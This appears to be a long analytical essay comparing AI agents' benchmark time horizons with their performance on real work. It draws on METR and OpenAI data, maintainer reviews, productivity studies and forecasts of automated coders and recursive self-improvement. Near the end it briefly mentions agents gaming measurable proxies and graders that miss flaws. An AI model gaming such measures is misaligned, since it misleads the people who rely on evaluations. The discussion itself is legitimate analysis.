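The larger problem is that Naam's conversion extends beyond the range METR has measured well. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of around 130 hours, but no task in METR's 228-task suite was longer than 30 hours. Estimates within that range are also imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shouldn't be taken literally. METR's measured horizons for its best agents are also probably somewhat too long. If the conversion keeps that error, the ratio is too high.

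Naam acknowledges the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure. The article's other comparison replaces the index with the horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that forecast rapid progress toward superintelligence, and gives even larger ratios, 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. The scenario was therefore far from the internal data, but a forecast can't confirm that the index-based horizons are accurate.

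Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. If Anthropic's agents do much better on real work than OpenAI's, dividing the best model's benchmark horizon by OpenAI's field horizon makes the gap look too large. The matched ratios of 33 and 41 don't have this problem. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls on it to do so.

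### Errors in the field horizons

If researchers delegate mainly the tasks that they expect agents to manage, the field horizon is longer than it would be for all their work, and the ratio is too small. OpenAI's September data suggest that this happens. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, so researchers apparently did most of it themselves. Because agents are cheap, people also give them tasks that they will probably fail, which has the opposite effect. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

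Some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for the cause of a slowdown that was only random variation, or request an experiment on a dataset that the agent has no permission to open. METR removes such tasks when it finds them, but staff delegate new ones every day. Impossible tasks make the ratio too high, and their effect is greatest when the required success rate is high. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80%.

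The two-band calculation shows how much difference this could make. The table assumes the same share of tasks is impossible at every length, and gives the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

If one task in five is impossible, the agents' October horizon is almost three times as long, and Naam's ratio of 33 falls to about 12. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections. The shares in this table are illustrations; 20% seems high for tasks that researchers choose themselves, but a few percent seems likely.

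The estimates of human time probably matter more. METR measures its horizons in contractor hours, whereas OpenAI's estimates are for work inside OpenAI and probably reflect how long a colleague who knows the code would take. If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own software issues, a task that takes a colleague 12 minutes would take a contractor 1 to 3.6 hours. Measured in contractor time, the ratio of 33 would fall to roughly 2 to 7.

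This correction is very uncertain because it comes from five issues at one organization, and OpenAI's classifier may have estimated hours for a less knowledgeable person. But if the ratio does compare different kinds of hours, much of it reflects the value of knowing the company rather than a weakness that appears only outside benchmarks.

Random errors in the time estimates also raise the ratio. If some half-hour tasks end up in the four-to-eight-hour band and some six-hour tasks in a much shorter one, success will appear to depend less on length than it does, which shortens the estimated 80% horizon. This estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the two-band calculation would give an 80% horizon of 24 minutes instead of 16. At 37%, it would give less than 10 minutes. The 50% horizon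 would barely change in either case, because it is close to the task lengths that OpenAI measured.

Finally, an intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was failing. A researcher might see a promising early result and ask for something more ambitious, or answer a question that the agent was right to ask. If one in five of the two-to-four-hour tasks that missed OpenAI's standard in October did so only because of a harmless interruption, the success rate would be 57% instead of 46%. Counting harmless interruptions as failures is right for measuring how long agents can work alone, but it makes the ratio too high for measuring how much work they can do with a colleague nearby.

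A lack of intervention can also make agents seem more successful than they are. A researcher running four agents may not notice that one has gone wrong, and work completed without intervention may still be poor. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop."

### How large the gap is, and whether it is growing

The table below compares success rates at the task lengths OpenAI measured, which avoids an uncertain extrapolation to 12-minute tasks. It uses the matched benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% success and METR's typical slope. The middle columns assume that OpenAI estimated how long tasks would take its own staff, and convert those estimates to contractor time.

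| Estimated human time | Benchmark prediction | If contractors take 5 times as long | If contractors take 18 times as long | OpenAI, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 89% | 67% | 41% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 82% | 53% | 28% | 35% |

A company that treats an hour on the benchmark as equal to an hour of its own staff's work would overestimate the agents' success rate by more than 40 percentage points. This is the best-supported part of Naam's case, and it holds even if the ratio of 33 is inaccurate.

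The actual results fall between the two contractor columns. Unfamiliarity with the company could explain the whole gap if the multiplier were about 13, which would reproduce both rows. The multiplier is probably lower, because newcomers lose a smaller share of their time on tasks that last several hours than on the short issues METR studied. At a multiplier of five, the remaining gap of about 20 points would have to come from messiness, impossible tasks and interventions.

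Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. In the two-band calculation, the field horizon at 80% success rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. If benchmark horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they grew almost fourfold over those seven months, so the gap at 80% roughly tripled.

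At 50% success, by contrast, the field horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. The gap between benchmark and field horizons grew by only about half. That increase could easily disappear if researchers gave agents harder work in October than in March, or if benchmark horizons grew a little more slowly than METR's latest trend.

Agents at OpenAI have therefore become much more likely to finish long tasks, but the length of task they can do reliably has hardly changed. That may be partly due to failures that better models can't prevent. If one task in five were impossible, for example, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would have more than doubled, from 19 minutes to 44. But a researcher can't usually tell in advance which tasks are impossible, and still has to check the agent's work on every task.

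## From a passed test to work that is accepted and used

Suppose an agent fixes a rounding error in the invoicing product and the tests pass. Someone who maintains the product still has to accept the change, the company has to release it, and customers have to use the new version. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues can inspect, comment on and merge into the main copy of the code. Most coding benchmarks check only whether the tests pass.

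### Whether maintainers would merge it

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the changes, the latest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

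The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so even good work often fails a single review. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their test pass rate on average, and maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, which implies that the maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI changes that passed the tests.

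The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

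The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and couldn't respond to the review as a human developer normally would. METR says that better prompting might solve many of the quality problems and that the results don't establish a limit on what agents can do. However, METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the benchmark's tests. It found an exception on only one of the 27 issues it checked. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the difficult problems OpenAI audited had tests that reject correct solutions, so some good changes may have counted as failures at both stages.

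Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate. This is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only models that were the best available when released.

FrontierCode, a benchmark for newer models, builds maintainers' standards into its grader. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each one. The grader combines tests with rubrics for style, test quality and whether the change sticks to what the task requires. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

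| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the highest in its comparison.

A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets, so the average score isn't an acceptance rate. Opus 5.5 averaged 45.5%. Because no attempt can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of its attempts met every blocking criterion. If those attempts averaged 80%, they would make up about 57% of the total.

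The six models' scores fell within eight points on version 1.1 but spanned 22 points on version 2.0. The larger tasks may have exposed real differences, or some developers may have trained their models on tasks like those in the older version. The maintainers wrote their criteria in advance, so the grader can miss a flaw that nobody anticipated. In METR's study, by contrast, maintainers read each change.

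### From merged code to software in use

Some companies now merge most of what agents write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI.

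He and colleagues can tie only part of this increase to individual developers' use of AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues whose use hadn't changed, which gave a factor of 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it, so the total effect of AI is a factor between 1.46 and 2.09. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

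The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, which is reassuring, but reviewers were also looking less closely. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers usually undo a change because someone notices that it caused trouble, and they may never notice a subtle mistake or code that is hard to maintain.

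The company merged about 85% of pull requests at the end of the study, more than twice the unadjusted acceptance rate in METR's study. Its developers had newer models and could direct the agents and repair their work before submitting it. Lighter review probably helped too. Human review hasn't declined everywhere, though. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. About 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI got a human review, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for it.

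Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

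| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits thus rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Developers may have put more into each release, in which case 30% understates the gain in finished software. Lines of code exaggerate the gain much more than commits do, because an agent can write 200 lines where a person would write 20. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

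Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and measured their use by the number of ratings or downloads. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch hasn't increased in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of them now fail to attract even a modest audience. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, such as the invoicing product, whose users don't have to discover it.

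### Randomized trials of developers' speed

Developers in these studies chose whether to use AI, and those who did may differ from the rest. METR ran a randomized trial in 2025 to avoid this problem. Experienced open-source developers worked on issues in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. As Demirer and colleagues note, AI made them 19% slower. The developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

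Developers in the trial were slower with AI tools, even though the best models of the time could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's later study of maintainers makes this a little less surprising, because a developer who has to repair or rewrite half of the changes that pass the tests may save no time. But the trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about current agents.

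In February 2026, METR reported newer data that pointed to a speedup. Its size is uncertain because many developers no longer wanted to do even some of their tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI.

Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and saves nothing on the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the measured saving would be 14%, and if all five are held back, it would be zero. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to tasks that enter the trial.

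### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest sign that agents' work has a large combined effect in practice comes from AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

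The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

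METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or 1.3 times as fast using the lower estimate of 1.4 for the total speedup.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The acceleration is also much clearer with unreleased models included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

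This evidence is more valuable than a count of pull requests because a better model is an AI company's finished product. Agents could triple the amount of code at Anthropic without improving its next model. If the acceleration is real and AI caused most of it, a good part of the agents' work held up in review, experiments and training. But the index consists of benchmark scores, which training on similar tasks can inflate. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work.

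Cotra (2026), who didn't take part in METR's assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' labor. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms and training methods. If better methods normally provide half to two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total.

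Better methods in turn depend on both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the gain in labor must be the square of the gain in methods. Cotra allows for a 2- to 3-fold gain in methods, which requires a 4- to 9-fold gain in labor, and then raises the labor figure to about 10-fold because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, but developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

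The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a labor gain of about 3 before the final adjustment.

### Missing skills and limited capacity

Gains can disappear between a passed test and a useful result because the agent's work isn't good enough, or because reviewers, coordination or demand limit how much good work anyone can use. Only poor work is a failure of transfer. If agents at the invoicing company submit $N$ changes a month that pass the tests, reviewers have time for $R$, and a share $a$ of what they read is acceptable, the company merges

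$$M = a \cdot \min(N, R)$$

Suppose a company's agents submit 300 changes that pass their tests, but its reviewers have time to check only 100, and half of those are acceptable. The company merges 50 and loses five-sixths of the passing changes. If every change were acceptable, it would merge 100, so better skills alone could at most double the number merged. Tripling the number of reviewers would raise it to 150. Submitting 600 changes of the same quality would not increase the number merged, because the reviewers could still check only 100.

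Demirer and colleagues explain their results by limited human capacity. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight, which is a simplification, the output of a stage is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is what arrives from the previous stage and $H$ is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising $X$ to 2.8 while $H$ stays the same raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

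However, Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain. The gains would shrink in a similar way if the agents' changes were often not worth releasing. The marketplace data have the same problem, since new applications might go unused because they are bad or because people haven't found them yet.

He and colleagues provide better evidence of a shortage of reviewers. AI-written pull requests at the company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, though we would expect them to if they were worse. But AI adoption raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents may lack experienced employees'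 knowledge of the older code, which would be a failure of transfer. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause.

METR's maintainer study separates the explanations most clearly. METR paid the maintainers by the hour to read every passing change, so a shortage of reviewers couldn't have caused the rejections, and a lack of demand couldn't have either, because there were no customers. FrontierCode also judges only the change itself. Neither result shows how many of the rejected changes an agent could fix after one round of comments. OpenAI's success rates on delegated tasks don't show this either, because they exclude tasks on which a person had to step in.

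Randomized trials of developers' speed measure the combined effect of poor code changes and the time people spend reading good ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic also measures a combined effect, but much of the loss there may have nothing to do with agents' skills. Cotra argues that a tenfold gain in labor would only double progress, largely because researchers still need computing power to run their experiments.

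## Forecasts that extend benchmark trends to real work

Forecasters extend benchmark trends to predict when AI will do whole jobs. The dates they predict depend on how they adjust for the gap between benchmark scores and the ability to do real work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes detailed forecasts of this kind and has several times changed how it adjusts for this gap.

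Its main milestone for software is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which also matches the best people at research taste, the ability to choose directions and experiments and learn from the results.

### The horizon an automated coder needs

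In 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used two methods. One extended METR's time horizon trend. The other predicted when agents would master RE-Bench's machine learning problems, then explicitly allowed for imperfect transfer by adding time for them to progress to real-world tasks.

The group's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), handles the gap less explicitly. It converts METR's trend over time into a trend over *effective compute*, the computing power that present-day training methods would need to produce an equally capable model. It then extends this trend until the horizon reaches a required length, at which point it assumes that AI can do all coding tasks. The choice of required length has to account for everything METR's tasks leave out.

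Forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland set different requirements. Kokotajlo chose an 80% horizon of three years, and Lifland chose around 125 years. Few coding tasks take anyone three years, and one commenter called both figures "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and research taste the bottleneck. Another commenter defended a long requirement because it allows for tacit knowledge, which engineers have but have never written down.

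According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Kokotajlo also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in Kokotajlo's forecast and from early 2032 to mid-2030 in Lifland's.

The one-year requirement is a judgment that the available data can hardly test. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, 125 times as long. It is also unclear how much real work a one-year benchmark horizon would represent. If the factor of 33 between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's field data also applied at this length, an agent with that horizon would have a field horizon of about 60 hours.

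### Whether each doubling gets easier

AI Futures Project expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. It points out that length doesn't limit people the way it limits agents, since many bad writers produce very long books. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, but a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. This is an argument that skills eventually transfer from long tasks to longer ones. For example, an agent that can do a year's work would already have most of the skills it needs for two years' work.

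If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, $n$ doublings take

$$T = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

The table starts from an 80% horizon of one hour and a first doubling of four months. Reaching one working year takes about 11 doublings, and reaching 125 years takes about 18.

| Time per doubling | Years to a one-year horizon | Years to a 125-year horizon |
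|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% each time | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Stays the same | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Rises by 10% each time | 6.2 | 15.2 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement about the required horizon changes the forecast date by only about seven months if doublings get easier, but by nine years if they get harder.

The full model is similarly sensitive. METR noted in January 2026 that changing this one parameter could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. With Kokotajlo's other settings kept the same, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one moved the date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the time horizon doubled every four months.

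In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned toward the view that growth had been faster since 2024 because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace. He thought this more likely than doublings getting easier. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, which fits his explanation. If he is right, and much of the training took place in environments that resemble the tests, the faster trend is also a worse guide to real work.

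METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids time horizons altogether. Its author, Thomas Kwa, considers them too poorly defined to determine how fast the doublings speed up. In Kwa's model, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate depends on effective compute $E$:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{50}/E)^{v}}$$

Here $E_{50}$ is the level of effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and $v$ determines how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. Going from 50% of tasks to 99% requires multiplying effective compute by $99^{1/v}$. Kwa guesses that $1/v$ is between 1.5 and 4.2, which puts the multiplier between about 1,000 and about 240 million. With the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, effective compute rises 13-fold a year, so the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

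Unlike these durations, Kwa's simulations account for the speedup from automation itself and the later slowdown in the growth of computing power. Their median date for 99% automation is in 2032. They still rely on the transfer assumption, through $v$, and Kwa names the relation between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of two key uncertainties.

### Forecasts based on work inside AI companies

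By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had come to doubt its original method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the current uplift was 2, the required uplift was 20, and the uplift minus one doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

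Uplift already reflects vague requests, missing context and time spent checking, so this method requires much less extrapolation from the data to real work. But it depends partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, and people can misjudge uplift. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The method also assumes that AI will start to help with the remaining tasks as steadily as it did with earlier ones.

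In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

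| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

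None of the first four methods extends a time horizon, but benchmarks still influence the dates, and the five dates aren't independent confirmations. The 1.7 figure rests largely on an index of benchmark scores and is too high if the index overstates the gain in research ability. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3. If AI caused about 80% of that, its contribution would be only about 1.2, and the forecasters would have had much less reason to move their dates.

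### How long a gap delays a forecast

If horizons at work are always $k$ times shorter than on benchmarks, they reach any given length $\log_2 k$ doublings later. With a doubling time of $d$ months, the delay is

$$\text{delay} = d \log_2 k$$

For $k = 33$ and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is $3.6 \times 5.04$, or about 18 months. It is this short because horizons grow tenfold a year at that rate. If differences between contractors' and employees' hours explain most of the gap and the true factor is between 2 and 7, the delay is four to ten months.

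This works only if both horizons grow at the same rate. The last column of the next table instead assumes that the field horizon doubles every seven months, an illustrative rate taken from the benchmark trend that METR (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025. The starting points are October's estimated 80% horizons, which are 6.6 hours on benchmarks and 12 minutes in the field.

| Required 80% horizon | Months until benchmarks reach it | Further delay in the field, same growth | Further delay in the field, slower growth |
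|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | 9 | 18 months | 44 months |
| One working month | 17 | 18 months | 51 months |
| One working year | 30 | 18 months | 63 months |

If growth is slower in the field, the delay depends on the requirement, so adding a fixed number of months can't correct the forecast. OpenAI's data don't show which growth rate is right. They imply a doubling time of about five months at 50% success, but almost no growth at 80%.

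The delay also depends on whether successive doublings get faster or slower. In the earlier example that starts with a four-month doubling, a 33-fold gap at the one-year mark causes a delay of about five months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and almost six years if each takes 10% more.

Adding 18 months to the AI Futures Project's dates would be a mistake, though, because the one-year requirement for an automated coder already partly allows for the gap, and the forecasts based on uplift start from work inside companies.

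### Splitting a long project into short ones

Agents may not need very long horizons to complete long projects. Cotra argued in March 2026 that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. People usually can't split a one-hour debugging job usefully, because each action depends on the result of the one before. A month-long project is fairly easy to split, and companies almost always split work that takes several person-years. If this were true in an extreme form, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project while others did the pieces, and good records would mean that no single agent had to remember the whole.

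A colleague of Cotra's at METR suggested that the calendar time a large team needs might measure a task's difficulty better than the hours one person needs. The two measures are similar for the tasks in METR's suite, the longest of which Cotra estimates at perhaps 20 hours, but diverge for bigger projects. If the colleague is right, horizons measured in one person's hours should soon grow faster than exponentially.

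The argument assumes that a long project requires little beyond completing its parts. Cotra doubts this will fully hold, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might itself be a two-month task.

Two months is about 330 working hours. On METR's typical curve, an agent that succeeds at 80% of 80-hour tasks would succeed at about 54% of 330-hour ones. Its success rate at dividing a project may be lower, since a bad division may not show until the finished pieces fail to fit together. A person could divide the project instead, but two of the six months would then still be human work, so human labor could fall by at most two-thirds.

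The pieces need checking too. Six months of work divides into about 13 pieces of 80 hours each, and an agent with an 80% chance of completing each piece would complete all 13 only 5% of the time. With a reliable check after each piece and up to three independent attempts, this would rise to 90%. In practice, agents that fail a piece once tend to be more likely to fail it again, so the true figure would be lower, but most of the gain comes from the checks.

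Existing experiments support a limited version of Cotra's argument. LongHorizon-Harness, which divides work and audits each piece, improved agents' results considerably, but its agent failed most long computer tasks. In HandsOffBench, agents did worse on subtasks inside a project than on the same subtasks alone. For most projects, dividing the work and keeping the parts consistent seems to be itself a long-horizon skill.

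Software with an exact specification is the main exception, because the specification already divides up much of the work and provides many of the checks. Cotra notes that agents have already written imperfect browsers and C compilers, which would take a person weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, agents will have time horizons of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. Even if a forecast based on such tasks is right about them, it could be badly wrong about an ordinary engineering job.

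### From mathematics to AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress on famous open problems in mathematics. AI solved them without showing much ability to pose deep questions or start new fields, but Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want a recipe that measurably improves a model, whether or not anyone can explain it, while mathematicians want to understand their subject.

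Patel also thinks much AI research rewards the same strengths, namely persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

This argument requires skill at well-scoped problems to carry over from proofs to experiments. Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method provides direct but discouraging evidence. Even with an objective score to aim at, the models without prior knowledge of the human method fell far short of it. The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence that the skill does carry over, but Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research work in August, so much of the speedup probably came from people working with agents.

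In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. The argument doesn't require current agents to be good at ordinary jobs, because the broad gains would come later, from better learning methods that narrow research agents discover. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for instance, and it turned out to work for many kinds of text and for images.

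This argument assumes that the measures agents optimize will transfer to real work, rather than the agents' skills. Cindy Wu objects that most of the work in AI research is defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mostly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

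This answer works well for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but less well for training agents on messy work, where someone has to define success. Even FrontierCode's carefully built graders can miss flaws. Agents that make rapid progress on measurable proxies could still produce models that are poor at work nobody knows how to grade.

### Skepticism about transfer and about feedback loops

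Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object that most evaluations of self-improving AI use tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and performance on open-ended ones, and expect the first to be a poor guide to the second. Their evidence includes the open-ended research test in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

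That test and the field data are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. The agents attempted two research questions in a single round, which can't establish a trend, though Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations suggest that agents are also getting better at open-ended work. The gap could still be growing if their verifiable skills are improving faster, as in the calculation with two growth rates. A forecast based on benchmarks would then need more than a fixed correction.

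Patel disagrees most clearly with Kapoor and colleagues about which side of the gap AI research is on. The rejected papers don't settle this, because a company can profit from a working training recipe even if the agent's paper about it is bad. But the agents' poor judgment would still matter in choosing which recipes are worth an expensive test.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect organizations and regulation to slow AI's effects. In medicine, for example, clinical trials could delay a new drug no matter how quickly AI discovered it. A perfectly capable agent would face the same delay, so this isn't an argument against transfer.

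Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a longer timeline for a different reason. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. They disagree mainly about the *software-only singularity*, a feedback loop in which better AI keeps finding ways to get much more out of the same computing power and roughly the same data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this loop is too weak to justify high confidence.

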